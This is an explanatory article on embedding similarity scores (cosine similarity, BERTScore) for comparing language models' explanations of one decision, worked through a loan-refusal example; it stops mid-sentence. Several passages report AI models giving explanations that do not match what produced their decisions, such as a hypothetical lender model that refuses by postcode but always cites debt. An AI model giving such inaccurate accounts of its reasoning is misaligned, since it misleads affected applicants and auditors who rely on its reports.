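# Embedding similarity scores for comparing natural-language explanations of one decision

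## What does it mean for two explanations of one decision to agree?

An embedding similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers use these scores to check whether the explanations that language models give for a decision agree with each other. A user can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for a decision and the reasons for it. If the user asks several times, or asks several models, the decision often stays the same while the reasons are worded differently. Researchers then need to determine whether the reasons also differ in meaning.

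Two common scores in this work are cosine similarity and BERTScore. Cosine similarity uses a trained model, the sentence encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers (a vector) called a sentence embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 1 means they point the same way. BERTScore pairs each token (a word or piece of a word) in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Both methods give a number for any two texts. How well that number reflects agreement depends on what "agreement" means, and people use the word in several senses.

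### One verdict, several rationales

A single input, such as a loan application, has a single verdict, the decision on it, such as "refused". Several rationales, or explanations, are short texts that state why the decision came out as it did. They come from repeated runs of one model or from different models given the same input. The question is whether they give the same reasons.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied language models as automatic judges. Two human-resources applications, one for performance reviews and one for "career vision statements", were given a list of instructions for writing their text. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether the text followed the instructions and wrote a justification for each answer. They judged the same text many times. An auditor in a regulated business needs both the answers and the justifications to stay consistent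 across runs, and Shergadwala considers manual auditing "untenable" at the volumes these systems produce.

Many finance researchers now use language models to turn company documents into numbers for statistical work. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from seven developers the same 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers take questions from analysts. Each model scored every transcript on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk, and justified each score. Researchers have reason to compare these justifications, because if two models give the same sentiment score for unrelated reasons, it is doubtful that they are measuring the same thing.

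The person the decision affects usually sees one rationale, and she might reasonably want to know whether a second run would have given a different reason.

None of these people can read every pair. With n rationales there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each of the n has n−1 partners and that count includes every pair twice. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a study of how to document simulation models, ran one prompt eight times on one paper with DeepSeek, which makes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of runs. The prompt held 44 questions, so the study used cosine similarity to compare 1,232 pairs of answers. A patient person could still have read that many. In the earnings-call study, seven justifications make 21 pairs for each transcript and each measure, or 531,258 pairs in all. At a minute a pair, reading them would take about 8,850 hours.

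### Five rationales for one refusal

Suppose a lender has refused a loan, and take these five rationales for the refusal:

| Label | Rationale | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | "The application was refused because the applicant's debt is high relative to income." | |
| P (paraphrase) | "We turned her down since too much of her pay already goes on repaying loans." | New wording, same reason |
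| N (negation) | "The application was refused, not because the applicant's debt is high relative to income." | Denies that debt was the reason |
| H (hedge) | "The application was refused possibly because the applicant's debt is high relative to income." | Debt is only a possible reason |
| F (factor swap) | "The application was refused because the applicant's rent is high relative to income." | Rent takes the place of debt |

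P is the outlier in wording because it shares no words with A. N and H each add one word to A's thirteen, and F changes one.

If we rank the explanations by the reasons they give, the order flips and P is the closest of the four to A. A is about how much she owes and P is about how much she repays out of her pay, but most readers would act on the two in the same way. They would act differently on N, which is a slightly odd sentence because it leaves open whether her debt is high and gives no other reason in place of the one it rules out. The ranking of N, H and F is less clear, and probably depends on what the reader wants the reasons for.

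The swap in F matters in practice to the applicant, who might spend a year paying off a loan when the obstacle was her rent. The U.S. Code entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, and *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires that statement to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons. This duty is not among the changes the CFPB lists for its 2026 amendments in *12 CFR Part 1002*. The sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a box for "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which is close to A, but none for rent. A creditor that treats rent as a separate factor is not allowed to just tick the closest box.

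### The parts that can agree or differ

It helps to take a rationale apart, because two of them can match in one respect and clash in another.

The most obvious part of agreement is whether the rationales cite the same factors, meaning the considerations they give as reasons. A and P cite debt relative to income, while F cites rent. Longer rationales often match only partly. If one cites debt and a short time in the job, and another cites debt and missed payments, they share one factor of three. Agreement also depends on how specific a factor has to be, such as whether "her finances" counts as the same factor as "her debt relative to income". The appendix to the US rule is strict about this. Under it, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

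Polarity is whether the rationale affirms or denies that a factor was a reason. A and N mention the same factor with opposite polarity, so a method that only lists the factors mentioned would score them as a perfect match.

H changes how certain the explanation is. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim without denying it, and "possibly" turns a statement about why the lender refused into a guess. Whether that counts as disagreement is a judgement call. An auditor who wants to know which factors recur might still treat the explanations as agreeing, but an applicant who has to decide what to fix probably would not.

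Rationales can also cite the same factors but weight them differently. One might say "Mainly her debt, and to a lesser extent her short time in the job," while another reverses the two factors. These rationales differ on what to fix first, and the difference matters under a rule that requires the principal reasons.

The inference is the step from the factors to the verdict, and two explanations can differ in it even when they cite the same evidence. If an applicant has never owned a credit card, one model may treat that as a sign of thrift and another as a sign that the applicant is untested. Boustanifar and Mansouri report similar cases with the earnings calls, in which models cited the same feature of a transcript and drew opposite assessments from it. Two such explanations would share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

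The last part, the verdict, is the easiest to compare, but a match there is weak evidence that the other parts match. Shergadwala found that the judge models repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala also measured "reasoning stability", the share of runs whose justifications fall into the largest group of near-identical ones. It was above 90% for questions about picking out particular items from the text, 35% to 83% for questions of tone and style, and as low as about 19% for quantitative checks such as word counts.

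The 19% depends on how finely Shergadwala grouped the justifications. The grouping was tight enough to separate a justification that gives the text's length as 155 words from one that gives 156. Under a 200-word limit, both lead to the same "yes" by the same route, so one could fairly call them the same reason with a different number. But the text has only one length, so when a judge reports several, at most one is right.

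The earnings-call study has a milder version of the same gap. For sentiment, the models' scores had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.85, while the semantic similarity of their justifications was 0.69. These numbers are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The 0.69 is also hard to interpret on its own because it combines every part of the rationale into one value. A dropped factor or a change of style can lower it, and readers can't tell from the value which one did.

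### Agreement and faithfulness

Suppose ten runs of the lender's model all return rationale A, word for word. The model might still have refused the application because of the applicant's postcode, and it might return A whenever it refuses anybody. The ten rationales would then agree completely but be false.

A rationale is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the decision. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) distinguishes this from consistency, which it defines as whether a model generates consistent explanations on similar examples. Comparing rationales with each other can only test consistency. Testing faithfulness requires evidence from outside the rationales, usually about behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) builds on this idea: if a model states that it turns down requests involving discrimination, the statement is meaningful only if it predicts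 what the model does with such a request. The equivalent test for the loan would be to lower the debt in the application, change nothing else, and see whether the loan is still refused.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example from the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. GPT-4 cited the very positive language of one review both to explain why the review was truthful and to explain why it was deceptive. Each explanation looks fine on its own. They argue that a faithful explanation has to count against the opposite verdict, so an explanation that supports both verdicts equally well cannot be faithful to either.

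They turn this into a measurement. Let q be the question, a the verdict, ¬a the opposite verdict, e the explanation, and M the probability that the model assigns. The score is

C′(e) = log [ M(a | q, e) / M(¬a | q, e) ] − log [ M(a | q) / M(¬a | q) ]

which is the change in the model's log-odds on the verdict once it has the explanation in front of it. For instance, if the model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.60 without the explanation and 0.75 with it, the odds go from 1.5 to 3 and the score is log 2, about 0.69. An explanation that moves nothing scores 0, and one that favours the opposite verdict scores below 0. On two sets of reviews, Zhao and Daumé classed between 62% and 86% of the explanations from Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 as inconsistent with the verdict they were supposed to support. Those models are old by now and the rate for current ones may be quite different.

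This consistency is between an explanation and its own verdict, not between two explanations, but Zhao and Daumé's training results are relevant to both. When they trained the models to produce explanations with higher scores, consistency rose by between 43.1% and 292.3%. They then estimated faithfulness by checking how well a second model, trained on the explanations, could predict the first model's verdicts on new reviews. This estimate improved by only between 1.5% and 9.7%. The percentages have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but a large gain in consistency came with a small gain in faithfulness.

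The credit rule requires faithfulness. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender whose model refuses by postcode but who writes A in every letter would break this rule each time, even though its letters would get the highest possible similarity score.

Disagreement between two explanations does not show that either is unfaithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, calls for stable explanations when the same system gets the same input again. It does not extend this criterion to different models, because two models can reach the same prediction by different internal reasoning and there are often several valid reasons for one event (the Rashomon effect). So if one model refuses the loan over debt and another over rent,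 A and F can both be faithful, and a low similarity score between them would not count against either model.

The same difference is more worrying between two runs of a single model, though it need not mean that either rationale is false. If a refusal rested on both debt and rent, one run could yield A and the next F. Each letter would give a true reason but fall short of the US rule, because the creditor has to disclose the principal reasons and one would be missing.

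## How are the similarity scores computed?

Cosine similarity compares rationales after each has been reduced to a single vector, while BERTScore keeps a separate vector for every token. Neither score separates a rationale into its factors, polarity and inference.

### From a text to one vector

Rationale A, for example, attributes the refusal to debt that is high relative to income. A program called a tokeniser splits this text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones break into pieces. The tokeniser also adds two special markers, one at the start and one at the end.

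The encoder then gives each token a vector. Many encoders descend from BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. BERT passes the tokens through 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector. As a result, "high" in A, which is about debt, gets a different vector from "high" in a sentence about a mountain.

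Longer texts have more token vectors, so the encoder has to pool them into a single vector of fixed size before two texts can be compared. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three pooling methods in *Sentence-BERT*. Mean pooling, their default, averages the token vectors. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of the opening marker. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors.

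The last step is the cosine of the angle between the two pooled vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose an encoder gave each token a vector of only two numbers. Text 1 has two tokens, with vectors (1, 3) and (5, 5), and text 2 has two, with vectors (6, 0) and (2, 6).

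| Pooling | Text 1 | Text 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 3) | (6, 0) | 0.32 |
| Mean | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Max | (5, 5) | (6, 6) | 1.00 |

For the mean, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The same two texts score 0.32 or 1.00 under the other rules. The developers of an encoder normally fix the rule when they train it, so users rarely have to choose. Anyone who changes the rule by accident will get different scores.

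Cosine ignores length, so the vectors (5, 5) and (6, 6) have a cosine of 1 although they are not equal. Some encoders give every vector length 1, including some of those listed in *Pretrained Models*, from the widely used sentence-embedding library Sentence Transformers. For such vectors, the cosine is the dot product, and ordinary distance ranks pairs in the same order, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). The choice of measure matters little in practice. Reimers and Gurevych also tried two kinds of distance and got roughly the same results.

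### How training brings texts together

Pooling BERT's vectors without further training does not work well. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, and that task does not push the averages of two paraphrases towards each other. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on seven semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets, in which people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. They computed the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. The average correlation was 0.55 for mean-pooled BERT vectors, 0.29 for first-token vectors and 0.61 for averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

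Further training raised the correlation to 0.75 for the smaller BERT. This training runs the same encoder on both texts of a pair, computes a loss (a number that is high when the two embeddings are badly placed) and adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss. Reimers and Gurevych used a different loss for each kind of training data.

For the 0.75 model, they used about a million sentence pairs from natural language inference (NLI), each with the label "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A small classifier predicts the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them:

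o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

W is a table of weights trained along with the encoder, and softmax turns the output into three probabilities. After training, the classifier is no longer used, only the cosine between u and v. This loss sets no target for the cosine, so it is a little surprising that the cosines work as well as they do as similarity scores.

When people have rated the pairs, the loss can be the squared difference between the cosine and the rating, with both on the same scale.

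Triplets are a third kind of data. Each has an anchor a, a positive text p that should lie close to it and a negative text n that should lie further away. The loss is

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

where the letters stand for the embeddings. If p is at a distance of 0.8 from the anchor and n at 1.2, the loss is 0.8 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.6. It falls to zero only when n is at least 1 further away than p.

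Reimers and Gurevych used triplets from Wikipedia, in which the positive comes from the same section of an article as the anchor and the negative from a different section. One anchor is about Alice Arnold joining the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988, and its positive is not a paraphrase but a sentence about the media attention she gained in 2012. An encoder learns whatever kind of similarity its training pairs have, which in this case is a shared theme.

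Later developers often used a contrastive loss, which needs only pairs of texts that belong together. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the description of a small and popular encoder on the site that hosts it, outlines the method. The developers put many pairs into a batch and computed the cosine between every possible pairing, right or wrong. A typical form of the loss for text i is

L = −log [ exp(c·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sᵢⱼ) ]

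where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between text i and the partner of text j, and c is a constant that sharpens the differences. The fraction is the probability given to the true partner. For example, in a batch of three pairs, say a text has a cosine of 0.8 with its own partner and 0.5 and 0.3 with the other two. With c = 10, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss about 0.06. If the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the fraction would drop to about 0.50 and the loss would be 0.70. Training therefore raises the cosine with the true partner and lowers the cosine with the others, which are usually about something else.

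The texts in a training pair can belong together in many ways. Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2* lists 21 training datasets for a larger encoder, including NLI pairs, questions with their answers, web searches, image captions and scientific papers. An answer rarely means the same as its question. None of the datasets is a collection of explanations for decisions, so anyone who scores rationales is relying on the encoder to generalise.

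### What separate embeddings save and cost

BERT can also compare two texts directly if it gets both as a single input, a setup called a cross-encoder, but every pair then needs its own run. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With embeddings, the encoder runs once per sentence and the whole job takes about five seconds. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings* uses one command to compute the cosines for every pair among three sentences, which are 0.67, 0.10 and 0.14.

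This saving is much smaller for rationales. Embeddings replace n(n−1)/2 runs with n, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of (n−1)/2. The factor is about 5,000 for the 10,000 sentences, but only three for the earnings-call study, which compares justifications in groups of seven and so takes 177,086 runs instead of 531,258. Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason to use embeddings for comparing a handful of explanations, though it is a good reason to use them for searching a large archive.

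Comparing embeddings is less accurate than using a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together, because the encoder has to embed each text without access to the other. Reimers and Gurevych tested both methods on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Their dataset is unusually close to the problem of comparing rationales, since two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims and give similar reasoning. When the models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, the cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, and the embedding cosines 0.51. When the training data covered all three topics, the gap almost vanished (0.75 against 0.74). So an encoder can learn to embed arguments by their reasoning, but what it learned from two topics did not transfer well to a new one.

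### Common encoders and their length limits

Most researchers download an encoder instead of training one, commonly all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or all-mpnet-base-v2. In *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare explanations from language models with explanations people had written for the same audience. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro scored lower than the older GPT-3.5, which Qiu and colleagues attributed to the two newer models' tendency to write long, very detailed lists.

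Both encoders are several years old, but their library is still under development. Sentence Transformers' *SentenceTransformers Documentation* announces version 5.1 and a move from a university laboratory to the company Hugging Face. In 2025 and 2026, researchers can also use encoders built on large language models. These models normally process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Developers therefore often use that vector as the embedding instead of averaging all the token vectors, but the cosine step is the same.

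Every encoder has a length limit. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2 it is 256 tokens, very roughly 200 English words, and the software drops any text beyond that without a warning. According to a reply in the Hugging Face discussion thread *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, the limit is deliberate, because it roughly matches the length of the training texts and encoders do not automatically handle longer ones. In another Hugging Face thread, *max model size / max seq length*, a member of the Sentence Transformers team recommends a limit of 384 tokens for all-mpnet-base-v2 and confirms that the model crashes above 512.

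The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 tokens of a text. Rationale A is far too short to be affected, but the long reasoning that many current models write before an answer can exceed this limit. If two such texts begin with the same 256 tokens about the applicant's file and then give different reasons for refusing her, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 assigns them the same vector and the cosine is 1. Counting the tokens before computing the scores shows which texts would be cut off.

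### BERTScore, token by token

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) calls the text being tested the "candidate" and the comparison text the "reference". A model such as RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, gives each token in both texts a contextual vector, and BERTScore keeps these vectors separate instead of pooling them. They come from an intermediate layer (layer 17 of 24 in the large RoBERTa) because Zhang and colleagues found that scores from the final layers agreed less well with human ratings of translations.

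The next step is a table with the cosine between every candidate token and every reference token. Here is an invented one, for a candidate of two tokens and a reference of three:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Candidate token 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Highest in column | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

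Precision P is the average of the row maxima, and recall R is the average of the column maxima. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two. With m candidate tokens, n reference tokens and sᵢⱼ for the cosine in row i and column j,

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, P = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and R = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767, so F1 = 0.806.

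The matching is "greedy", meaning each token gets its best match even if another token has the same one. For example, candidate token 2 is the best match for both reference tokens 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimizing the matching over the whole sentence, but found no consistent improvement.

The formulas don't depend on word order, so order can affect the score only through the contextual vectors, which capture some of it but not all. Zhang and colleagues tested this with question pairs in which swapping words can change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, and METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, reached 0.532. On ordinary question pairs, both reached about 0.76.

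### Rare words and the baseline

In a plain average, "the" counts as much as "debt". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare tokens more influence:

idf(w) = −log(k/M)

where M is the number of reference texts and k is the number that contain the token w. Precision and recall then become weighted averages. If the three reference tokens in the table had weights of 0.5, 1 and 2.5, recall would be (0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.6)/4 = 0.69 instead of 0.767, because the rarest token has the worst match. The weighting clearly helped with image captions, but for translations it made little difference.

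Weighting words by rarity can go badly wrong when all the texts explain the same decision. *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, a rewrite of BERTScore for the newer ModernBERT model, computes a word's weight as log((M+1)/(k+1)), where M is the number of texts and k is the number that contain the word. Adding 1 to k avoids dividing by zero. Suppose a researcher computes the weights from ten rationales for the same refusal. If all ten mention debt, the weight of "debt" is log(11/11) = 0, so matches on the reason for the refusal add nothing to the score. A word that appears in only one rationale has a weight of log(11/2) = 1.70, even if it is an odd choice of phrase. Computing the weights from a larger and more varied collection of texts would avoid this.

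The other adjustment, baseline rescaling, deals with the narrow range of raw scores. Zhang, Kishore and Wu, in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, report that scores from the large RoBERTa are often between 0.85 and 0.95. To spread them out, the developers paired up random sentences from the web, took the average score of these pairs as a baseline b, and replaced each score x with

x′ = (x − b) / (1 − b)

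A pair that scores no better than random sentences now gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. With an invented baseline of 0.7, the F1 of 0.806 from the table becomes 0.106/0.3, or about 0.35. The pairs keep their order because the same linear formula is applied to every score.

The real baseline for the large RoBERTa is higher. The software documentation *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023) reports one result as an F1 of 0.9593 before rescaling and 0.7590 after it. Solving the formula for b gives (0.9593 − 0.7590)/(1 − 0.7590), which is about 0.83. Two unrelated sentences therefore score about 0.83 on average.

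A raw BERTScore of 0.90 and a rescaled score of 0.41 can be the same result, and papers do not always specify which version they report. Rescaling is off by default in the version of BERTScore that Hugging Face distributes. Rescaled scores also depend on the model, since each model has its own baseline. The default for English is the large RoBERTa, but the 2023 documentation recommends deberta-xlarge-mnli because its scores agree better with human ratings. The software prints a short code with the model, layer and settings, which its developers ask researchers to publish with their scores. According to the documentation, the software cuts text longer than 510 tokens when it uses RoBERTa.

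### Scoring without a reference

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to grade machine translations and image captions. It compares the machine's text, called the candidate, with a person's version, called the reference, which is treated as correct. Precision measures how much of the candidate the reference supports, and recall measures how much of the reference the candidate covers. For individual sentences in Czech-to-English translation, the F1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 for BLEU, the usual metric at the time, which counts shared sequences of words.

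Some studies of repeated runs score each run against a reference text. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation*, had a system of language models write health advice about wildfire smoke ten times with the same instructions, and scored each run against Google's own recommendations. These scores measure how close each run is to Google's text. Directly measuring whether the runs agree requires scoring them against each other, because two runs can be equally close to Google's text and still give different advice.

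When two rationales are compared, neither is a reference, so the choice of candidate is arbitrary. Swapping them turns the rows of the table into columns, which exchanges precision and recall (0.767 and 0.85 in the example) but leaves F1 at 0.806. F1 is therefore the natural choice for comparing rationales. Cosine similarity also stays the same when the texts are swapped, since cos(u, v) = cos(v, u).

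A large gap between precision and recall suggests that one rationale contains something the other lacks, though this could be padding as easily as an extra factor. For example, if one rationale cites only debt and a second cites debt and a short time in the job, most tokens in the first have a good match in the second, but the second's words about the job have no good match in the first.

The software also accepts several references for one candidate and keeps the highest score. This suits translation, where a sentence has many good versions and matching any of them is enough. It would be misleading for ten rationales that split evenly between debt and rent, because each would score high against a similar rationale that gives the same reason. The average over all 45 pairs would at least include the 25 that compare a debt rationale with a rent rationale.

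More seriously, the comparison loses its standard of correctness, since a close match with an unverified rationale is no evidence that the candidate is right. BERTScore's agreement with human raters was also measured on translations and captions, where the raters were not judging whether two texts give the same reason. Even there, BERTScore sometimes disagrees with the raters. One of 560 machine translations had poor knowledge of English as an obstacle to finding work, where the reference had German. Human raters ranked this pair 558th for similarity, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

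### Compared with plain word overlap

Both scores are meant to improve on counting shared words. The Jaccard index, one of the simplest word-overlap measures, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. It is 12/13 = 0.92 for A and the negation N, 11/13 = 0.85 for A and the factor swap F, and 0 for A and the paraphrase P. TF-IDF cosine gives each text a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, usually the word's count multiplied by its IDF weight, and takes the cosine of the two vectors. A and P still score 0. The main advantage of embedding scores is that they can give P some credit. But on the dataset of arguments, before any training on arguments, TF-IDF had a higher rank correlation with human ratings (0.43) than averaged GloVe vectors (0.34) or InferSent, an earlier sentence encoder (0.27). Word overlap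 is also easier to check, because a reader can trace a Jaccard score back to the exact words that produced it, which nobody can do with the 768 numbers of an embedding.

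## Why do the scores reward shared wording and topic?

Embedding scores depend heavily on shared wording and topic, although they do more than count shared words. This has at least five causes: the way words get their vectors, the human ratings that developers train and test against, the texts contrasted during training, the averaging over tokens, and a direction that all embeddings have in common. The shared direction mostly raises every score, while the other four affect which pairs score higher.

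### Opposites appear in the same contexts

An encoder learns what a word means only from the texts that contain it. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) explains that embedding training places texts used in similar contexts near one another. This works well for most words but badly for opposites, because people use them in the same contexts. For example, "high" and "low" fit equally well in "Her debt is ___ relative to income," and BERT was originally trained to fill such gaps.

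The effect is easy to see in an older kind of word vector, which simply counts how often a word appears near certain other words. Here are some invented counts:

| Word | Near "debt" | Near "income" | Near "temperature" | Cosine with "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1.00 |
| low | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0.95 |
| large | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.74 |

A "high" debt and a "large" debt mean much the same thing. But people describe temperatures as "high" or "low", not "large", so the embedding for "high" ends up closer to the one for "low" than to the one for "large".

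Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, distinguish relatedness from similarity, and give "night" and "day" as words that are highly related but not particularly similar. Context mostly teaches an encoder relatedness. Further training can teach it to separate opposites, for example with NLI pairs labeled "contradiction", but how much it separates them depends on what that training rewards.

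### Human ratings give credit for topic

Many developers train or test their encoders on the ratings in STS datasets. Cer and colleagues ran the 2017 round of a yearly STS competition, in which raters used this scale:

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completely equivalent |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing |
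| 2 | Not equivalent, but they share some details |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic |
| 0 | Completely dissimilar |

The example for a score of 2 has one group flying out of a nest and another flying into it. The example for a score of 1 has a woman playing the violin and a young lady enjoying guitar music.

Two rationales for the same refusal would almost certainly get at least a 1 on this scale because they share a topic, and probably a 2 because both mention that a lender refused an application. A 2 is 40% of the maximum, and they would get it regardless of the reasons they give. The factor swap F might get a 3 when paired with A, if the rater regards debt and rent as important information that differs.

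Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, objects that this scale is based mainly on topic and leaves out other information, such as negation. This slightly overstates the problem, because a rater can treat a negation as an important difference. But the scale has no level for contradiction, and the nest example suggests that opposite claims should score higher than unrelated claims on the same topic. Someone comparing rationales might well want the reverse, because a rationale that denies debt was the reason conflicts with A, whereas one that cites a short time in the job could be true alongside it.

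Shared words alone predict these ratings fairly well. As a baseline, Cer and colleagues gave each sentence a vector that records only which words appear in it, and computed the cosines. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the best competitor. The baseline would have ranked 23rd among the 44 systems that entered all the main tracks, so half of them did worse. Those systems are from 2017 and current encoders are much better, but the baseline still shows how much an encoder can gain on this data by following shared words.

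The way the organisers chose the 2017 pairs may contribute to this. They used the cosine between sums of word vectors to find pairs of photograph captions with some overlap in meaning. They avoided pairs that already had NLI labels, including those marked as contradictions, so that the labels could not influence the ratings.

Other tests of encoders also favour topic. Cao points out that MTEB, the most popular collection of such tests, leans towards search, classification and clustering. People who search usually want results on the same topic. For example, someone who looks up whether debt leads to loan refusals would like to see articles on both sides. Cao warns that further training on negation could make an encoder worse at these tasks, so developers have a good reason to keep the emphasis on topic.

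### Random contrasts are too easy

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for placing a text closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. If those other texts are chosen at random, most are about other subjects, so an encoder that captures only the topic can do this almost perfectly.

Suppose there are 100 pairs in the batch, and the encoder gives a text about a loan refusal a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the 99 others, which are about recipes, football and so on. With the constant c set to 20, the loss is

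−log [ exp(16) / (exp(16) + 99 × exp(2)) ] ≈ 0.0001

With a loss this close to zero, training barely changes the encoder. Suppose one of the 99 is instead a text about the same refusal that gives a different reason. An encoder that registers only the topic also gives this text a cosine of 0.8, and the loss rises to about 0.69. The encoder can then reduce the loss only by distinguishing the two reasons.

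Developers call such a text a hard negative. These texts rarely appear by chance in a large mixed collection, so developers have to add them deliberately. Training on pairs that share a topic but differ in their reasoning seems to help, since Reimers and Gurevych's encoder compared arguments much better after training on rated pairs from the same topics.

### One changed word among thirteen

Averaging over tokens is a problem even for an encoder with ideal training. Suppose each of the thirteen words in Rationale A is one token, and each token has a vector of length 1 at a right angle to all the others. (We treat the two occurrences of "the" as different tokens.) The encoder averages these vectors, but the cosine ignores length, so we can use their sum instead.

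The negation N consists of A's thirteen tokens plus "not". The thirteen shared tokens contribute 1 each to the dot product, and the two sums have lengths √13 and √14:

cos(A, N) = 13 / (√13 × √14) = √(13/14) = 0.964

The hedge H also adds one token, so it gets the same score. The score doesn't depend on whether the extra word reverses the explanation or only weakens it. The factor swap F has thirteen tokens and shares twelve of them with A, so its score is 12/13 = 0.923. The paraphrase P shares none and scores 0. The ranking by score is nearly the reverse of the ranking by reasons.

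In general, adding k tokens to a text of n tokens gives √(n/(n+k)), and swapping one token gives (n−1)/n. Longer texts hide a small change better:

| Change | 13 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word added | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| One word swapped | 0.923 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Thirteen words added | 0.707 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

The last row shows that padding a rationale can lower the score more than reversing its meaning. If a lender adds to A a thirteen-word sentence about how to appeal, the score with the original drops to 0.71, even though the reason is the same. Rationale N, which denies the reason, still scores 0.96.

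BERTScore averages token matches instead of pooling the tokens into one vector, but adding "not" still changes the score little. Suppose all thirteen of A's tokens have a perfect match in N, and the best match for "not" is 0.4. With N as the candidate, precision is (13 + 0.4)/14 = 0.957, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.978. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 lowers this to 0.87, which is still high given that N negates the reason in A. IDF weights from a large general collection would raise the score further, because "not" is common and gets a low weight.

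This arithmetic is idealised. In a real encoder, the vectors of the other tokens shift with the context, so adding "not" also changes the vectors of "because" and "debt", which can push the cosine below 0.964. Real token vectors are also far from being at right angles to each other, which pushes the cosine up. The arithmetic therefore can't predict a particular encoder's score, although real encoders do often score a negated sentence as very close to the original, as Cao found. The arithmetic does show that a single word can count for more than a fourteenth of the text only if attention spreads its effect to the other tokens.

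### A direction that all embeddings share

If embeddings pointed in all directions equally, their average over many unrelated texts would be close to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, computed this average for 38 encoders from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences and found that it was large for most of them. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

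We can write each embedding as e = μ + ẽ, where μ is the average and ẽ is the part specific to the text. If embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between two random sentences is ‖μ‖², because the specific parts cancel out on average. Squaring the lengths that Ren and colleagues report gives the last column here:

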